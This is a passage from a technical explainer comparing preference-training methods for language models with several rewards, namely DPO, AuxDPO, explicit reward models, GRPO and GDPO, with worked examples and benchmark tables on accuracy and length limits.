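The last row shows the failure described earlier, in which DPO matches only the reward gap of 1 between the first and third responses. Comparing the responses more evenly fixes this, but adding more labels in the same proportions doesn't. The right proportions aren't obvious for a real network.

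Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which gives every response in the dataset an extra trainable number δ and changes the loss to

−log σ( z_w + δ_w − δ_l ) + a penalty

Here z_w is again how much higher the preferred response's implicit reward is than the rejected one's. The extra numbers, δ, can fit the part of a preference that the network can't represent. Without the penalty, they could fit everything and leave the language model unchanged. The penalty multiplies each δ by the gradient of its response's log-probability under the reference model, averages the results over the dataset and pushes that average towards zero. The extra numbers then account only for parts of the reward that don't change RLHF's solution, at least while the model stays close to its starting point.

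Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions on many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of the benchmark itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The gains are large, but the experiments didn't include an RLHF model, so they don't show that AuxDPO closes the gap with RLHF. AuxDPO's extra numbers may also help by absorbing mistaken labels, which would be useful even if the network had ample capacity.

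AuxDPO has one preference loss and doesn't specify how to weigh objectives. A developer using loss weighting could add AuxDPO's extra variables to each loss, but the combination would still average probabilities instead of rewards.

### How a reward model can help without new information

Swamy and colleagues, whose argument Shi and colleagues take up, point out that training a reward model on preference labels can lose information but cannot add any. They attribute RLHF's advantage to the difference between judging a response and writing one, because a model may need complicated behaviour to satisfy a simple scoring rule.

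A two-word response is enough to show the difference. Suppose the reward is 1 if the second word is "good" and 0 otherwise. After one possible first word, the reference model writes "good" 90% of the time, and after another, 10% of the time. The reward model can ignore the first word. The best language model can't, because the first word affects which second word is likely to follow. With beta at 1, it should multiply the odds of the better first word by

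(0.9e + 0.1) / (0.1e + 0.9) = 2.17

DPO therefore has to learn a preference between first words, even though the reward contains no such preference. In a long response, each token's probability has to account for everything that might follow it. This argument is compatible with the Hamiltonian-cycle result because it concerns how much data a model needs to learn the right preferences, not whether a model that ranks responses well can also write good ones.

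Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO need more data than a reward model. In their theoretical task, the reward for the first word depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order k log d / n, whereas DPO's is of order d/n. They cite evidence that 4 to 8% of a reward model's features may be enough. If 5% of 4,096 features matter and the constants are equal, DPO's bound is about 2.4 times the reward model's.

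Developers would probably gain less than the theorem implies. The better bound requires an estimator that searches for a small set of relevant features, which can take too much compute. The efficient alternative has a weaker bound of order √(k log d / n), which is worse than d/n at the sample sizes where the lower limit on DPO's error applies. Developers usually train reward models without either technique.

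Their experiment gives more practical support. Using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, they trained explicit reward models and DPO models to predict which response was better or safer. With fewer comparisons, the explicit models predicted better than the DPO models. A developer with a large helpfulness dataset and a small safety dataset could therefore fit an explicit reward model to the safety labels and use it for MODPO's margin.

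### Rewards that reinforcement learning can lose

Training on several explicit rewards does not guarantee that all of them are used. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls the problem described in the first section "reward collapse": GRPO gives a response the same advantage (its standardised reward within the group) whether it wins on one criterion or two. With the fix in NVIDIA's *GDPO*, a response that wins on two criteria gets twice the advantage of one that wins on a single criterion. A second rescaling, over the whole training batch, keeps the overall size of the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

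But the fix doesn't work in every case. Suppose two responses are correct but too long, and a third is short but wrong. With one point for correctness and one for length, each response has a total of 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. *GDPO* presents this pattern as one that its method can learn from. With equal weights, however, the standardised rewards still cancel:

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
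|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, standardised | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| Length, standardised | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unequal weights would break the tie, but they would do so under GRPO as well.

Larger groups also don't solve the problem that the previous section described for DPO pairs, where standardising erases the difference between the example pair's gaps of 1 and 4. In a group of 16 responses, half A and half B, GRPO on the weighted sum trains the model towards B, while GDPO gives A an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and trains the model towards A.

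GRPO correctly favors B, but its advantages don't reflect how much higher B's combined reward is. They would be the same if the difference were 25 instead of 0.25. GDPO therefore makes most sense for pass-or-fail checks, where the size of a reward difference has no further meaning.

The experiments in *GDPO* mostly use checks that a program can carry out. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools. They received a reward from −3 to 3 for making the correct call and another of 0 or 1 for following the required format. The table gives averages over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

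| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row matters because some developers, including DeepSeek for its V3.2 model, drop this division. In principle, dropping it preserves the difference between totals of 1 and 2, but here the model never learned the format. One possible reason is that when several responses make equally good calls, standard GRPO magnifies the small format difference between them, while the version without division leaves it small.

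### Weights that have little effect

Reward weights in reinforcement learning also don't always closely control the trade-off between rewards. In the mathematics experiments, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to satisfy, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it within about 100 steps while its accuracy dropped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

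Gating the length reward, so that only correct answers received it, worked better. The model could no longer earn the reward with a short wrong answer. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Method | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with the gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
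| GDPO with the gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, both methods lowered accuracy. GDPO with the gate raised accuracy and still made overlong answers much rarer. The gate also made the effect of the length weight more predictable, with the share of overlong answers rising steadily as the weight was reduced. A developer could apply the gate without reinforcement learning by using it to define the scores for regression on a fixed dataset.

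Without the gate, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, and less accurate in 4. It exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. On programming tasks with three rewards, for passing tests, length and not crashing, the two methods passed similar numbers of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong programs and fewer faulty ones. These results support GDPO over GRPO for this kind of task, but they include no DPO baseline.

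### What developers use, and the comparison still to run

In 2024, Xu and colleagues noted that the best-known products, ChatGPT and Claude, relied on reward models and reinforcement learning, while DPO often led academic benchmarks. Recent work with several rewards also uses reinforcement learning. *Decomposer* (2026) uses the GDPO algorithm to train a model to turn symbolic music into programs, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model to search for information before answering. Implementations of GDPO exist for the training libraries TRL, verl and NeMo-RL.

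This popularity doesn't show which approach handles several preferences better. The direct comparisons described earlier, for MODPO and MO-ODPO, used small models, and the broader studies of DPO and RLHF used single rewards or merged labels.

A more informative experiment would give every method the same preference labels, reward models and weights. It would train with both a DPO-style loss and a policy-gradient method such as GRPO, each on fixed responses and on freshly sampled ones. It could also test MODPO and regression on the fixed responses. Comparing the models at equal distances from the reference model, and again at equal compute, would separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of the loss. The test set should include prompts where a mild preference conflicts with an overwhelming one, because averaging rewards and counting wins produce different results on them.
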